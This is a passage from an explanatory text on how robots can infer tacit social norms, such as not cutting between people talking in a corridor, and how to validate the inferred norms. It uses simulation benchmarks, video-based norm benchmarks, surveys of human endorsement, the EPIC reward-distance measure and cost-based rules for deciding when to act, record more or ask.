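| Two people talking, 3 metres apart | Round | Between | Round |
| Two people talking, 1.5 metres apart, one leaning on the wall | Round | Round | Between |

Each row separates one rule from the other two. The researcher should write down the predictions before she records anyone, because it is easy to adjust a favourite rule afterwards until it fits. She also needs to record people in the new situations, which the *Overcooked* study did not do when it moved its agents to new kitchens.

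In NormGym, tests on new floor plans revealed failures that tests on the familiar one missed. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, then has to act on its final belief on both the familiar floor plan and a new one. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. For norms about where agents may go, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished the task without a violation in 69.4% of tests on the familiar floor plan. On new floor plans, Claude stayed at 69.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 44.4%. There were only 36 tests of each kind, so part of this gap may be chance. A simpler learner, which had a million steps of trial and error on each norm, fell from 44.4% to 8.3%, evidently because it had learned routes through one building. Across all 50 norms, Claude scored 55.3% on familiar floor plans and 51.3% on new ones.

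A poor score can result from inferring the wrong norm or from failing to follow the right one. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success on familiar floor plans rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked the norm out. The same control is worth running in the corridor. If the robot still cuts between people when given a hand-written rule against it, the planner is at fault.

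Old recordings can also rule out a norm if someone checks them for exceptions. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this norm while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only after it was penalized itself.

### Showing people the behaviour

Someone who cannot state a norm may still notice when a robot breaks it. *VideoNorms* (2025), a collection of norms found in American and Chinese videos, first asked annotators to write the norms from scratch. This took too long and left a lot of room for disagreement, so *VideoNorms* instead had a model propose norms and asked people whether each one was correct. This method limits people to approving or rejecting the norms the model proposes.

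Approval also means little without a comparison, because polite viewers may accept almost anything. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) used controls to address this. The study started from a survey in which 1,737 people rated how acceptable it was for a smart assistant to share different kinds of data with different recipients. Each person answered only about 170 of the 825 questions. To predict a missing answer, the researchers found at least five people with similar answers to other questions and averaged their ratings. On the five-point scale, the predictions were off by 0.60 on average, compared with 1.04 when using the average of all respondents. The researchers turned clearly positive predictions into permissions and clearly negative ones into prohibitions, and made no norms from the rest.

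They then asked each new participant 32 of the questions and predicted three norms for that person. They mixed these with three controls that had the same form but a random verdict. In total, 47 participants rated 141 predicted and 141 control norms from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 5 (completely appropriate). The predicted norms scored significantly higher than the controls (p = 0.003), with an average 24% of the way from the controls' average to the maximum of 5.

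That is a modest gain, though a random verdict will often be right by luck, and Serramia and colleagues doubt that even people's true preferences would score perfectly. The test also skipped the lukewarm predictions, which are presumably the hardest. Most importantly for tacit norms, the researchers inferred the norms from survey answers, not behaviour. The study is a good model for how to run the check, but not evidence that norms learned from demonstrations would pass.

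Viewers could rate films of three robots in the corridor without knowing which is which. One robot follows the inferred norm, one takes the shortest route, and one keeps as far from everybody as it can. If viewers like the very cautious robot as much as the one that follows the inferred norm, they approve of caution, and the researcher still does not know whether the inferred w is right.

It is better to ask whether the robot's behaviour is acceptable than what it should have done, because the second question often has more than one good answer. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three people what the camera wearer should do next in 30 video clips. Two people's answers matched the same action on the researchers' list in only 50% to 63% of clips, depending on the pair.

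### Asking whether people endorse the norm

The researcher can then put the norm into words, for example "the robot will go up to four and a half metres out of its way to avoid passing between people who are talking", and ask people whether they agree with it. Since people may endorse a rule just because it sounds plausible, she should mix in some rules she knows to be false. She should also show them what the rule implies in awkward cases, such as when the only other route would make the robot late with somebody's medicine, and ask again a few days later.

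Some people follow a norm and still reject it when they read it, as many did with the rule about physical contact. Sometimes they reject it because of the wording. If a person's own correction predicts her judgments better than the original wording does, the researcher should use the correction.

In other cases people reject the norm because they disapprove of their own behaviour. Suppose walkers take longer detours round managers than round cleaners. IRL would infer a larger w for managers, the contrast pairs would confirm it, and viewers might not notice anything odd in the films. Few people would endorse "interrupt cleaners sooner than managers" once they saw it written down. The robot should follow what people say on reflection rather than how they walk. The researcher should also ask the cleaners, because people who benefit from a norm may endorse it too readily.

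The hardest case is somebody who rejects the rule but still minds when the robot breaks it. She may say that the robot can drive between silent strangers, yet wince every time it does. The researcher can show her the conflict and let her think about it. Until she decides, the robot can take a route that fits both her statement and her reaction, which here is only a few metres longer. If there is no such route, the people affected have to choose which of their views the robot should follow.

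### Distance between reward functions

Researchers who test IRL algorithms in simulation often skip all this and measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. Gleave and colleagues introduced a widely used measure called EPIC, which takes three steps to compute.

1. Adjust both reward functions to remove differences that cannot affect the best behaviour.
2. Draw a broad sample of possible steps and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
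3. Take the distance to be √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

The adjustment in step 1 is

adjusted R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where action a leads from situation s to situation s′, γ is the discount factor, and the capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions. It removes rewards that cancel out, like those for reaching and leaving the noticeboard. *STARC* (2023), a general framework for such measures, shows that EPIC amounts to picking one representative from each family of equivalent reward functions, rescaling it, and measuring an ordinary distance.

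For a single choice of route, step 1 only subtracts a constant. If there are four routes, 10 or 14 metres long, each with or without a crossing, and the true w is 4.45, then an inferred w of 6.4 has a distance of 0.09 and a w of 0 has a distance of 0.41. It is sensible that 6.4 ranks closer than 0, but despite the small distance, the rewards with w at 4.45 and 6.4 favour different routes when the detour is 5 metres.

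Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much a robot can lose by planning with the wrong reward function, even in new surroundings. The guarantee weakens if the sample in step 2 rarely includes the moves a robot would make in those surroundings.

Checking an inferred reward function against the true one requires somebody to know the true one. In a simulation, the researcher wrote it, but nobody can write down the reward function behind a tacit norm. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods or from different data, and giving more credence to a large group that agrees. Disagreement shows that something is wrong, but methods that agree may share a mistake, such as missing a wave that no camera recorded.

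### Tests of norm judgment in first-person video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is one of several recent benchmarks that test whether models can judge what to do from the point of view of someone in the scene. It has 1,853 questions about first-person videos in which norms conflict, such as when a hiking partner is stuck in mud and helping is risky. The model chooses one of five actions and a justification for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the video it scored 22.1%, so the wording did not reveal the answers. Over 70% of errors came from reasoning about norms and under 25% from misreading the scene. The questions that Jung and colleagues altered came from this benchmark.

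*NoRA*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, disputes some of these answers. In one clip the camera wearer is mowing a lawn, and EgoNormia's preferred next action is to rake up the clippings, although the strip is unfinished. *NoRA* therefore has models propose their own actions and link each one to visible facts and reasons. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for the actions, the facts and the links between them. GPT-5.2 scored highest of 12 models, at 0.385. GPT-5.4 scored 0.553, but it was given the annotators' full instructions.

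These scores should not be read as percentages of competence. The three people who named a single action each averaged 0.257 for matching the reference actions, and some of their answers were probably reasonable but not on the list. But bad reasons do lower the score for the links. When the researchers kept the right actions and facts but swapped in reasons from other clips, that score fell from 0.998 to 0.577, a drop that a check of actions alone would have missed.

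A model that has learned a norm may also fail to act on it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 550 simulated tasks that they could complete with or without breaking an unstated norm, such as using a pedestrian crossing. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Stating the rule raised compliance to 63.8%. For Gemini 3 Pro, describing the relevant objects and positions without mentioning any rule raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, while providing general norms from a database raised it only to 24.5%. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have learned the norms but failed to recognize when they applied, so a robot that correctly answers questions about interrupting should still have to pass a test with camera images.

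Newer models may well score higher on all three benchmarks, but they mostly test familiar norms that a model could have learned from text. A high score would not show that a model can infer an unfamiliar norm from the people in one office.

### Acting, recording more or asking

How sure the researcher needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Serramia and colleagues propose a rule for turning a predicted preference into a norm. The preference ranges from −1 to 1, and the system's confidence in the prediction, c, ranges from 0 to 1. The system prohibits the action if the preference is at or below −1 + c/3 and permits it if the preference is at or above 1 − 2c/3. Otherwise it sets no norm and can ask the user. At full confidence, the cut-offs are −0.67 and 0.33, so permission is easier to reach than prohibition. That seems backwards when intruding is worse than being too careful,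 but they also suggest moving the cut-offs for sensitive situations.

A robot can make a similar calculation on the spot. Suppose going round people who are talking adds 2 metres to its route, an unwelcome interruption is as bad as 6 extra metres, and asking, by pausing until somebody waves it through or shakes their head, is as bad as 1. If p is the probability that the talkers would mind, driving through is as bad as 6p extra metres on average and asking is as bad as 1 + 2p, because the robot still has to go round if they mind. It should drive through when p is below 25%, ask when p is between 25% and 50%, and go round when p is higher. If one of them is crying and an intrusion is as bad as 40 extra metres, it should drive through only when p is below about 3%.

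More recording is worthwhile when the remaining explanations predict different behaviour in a situation that the researcher can film or stage and that the robot will meet often enough to matter. If people agree about what everyone does but disagree about what the robot should do, more recording will not help, and she has to ask them. She should also repeat the filming after the robot has been in the corridor for a few months, because people may have changed how they stand and what they tolerate.
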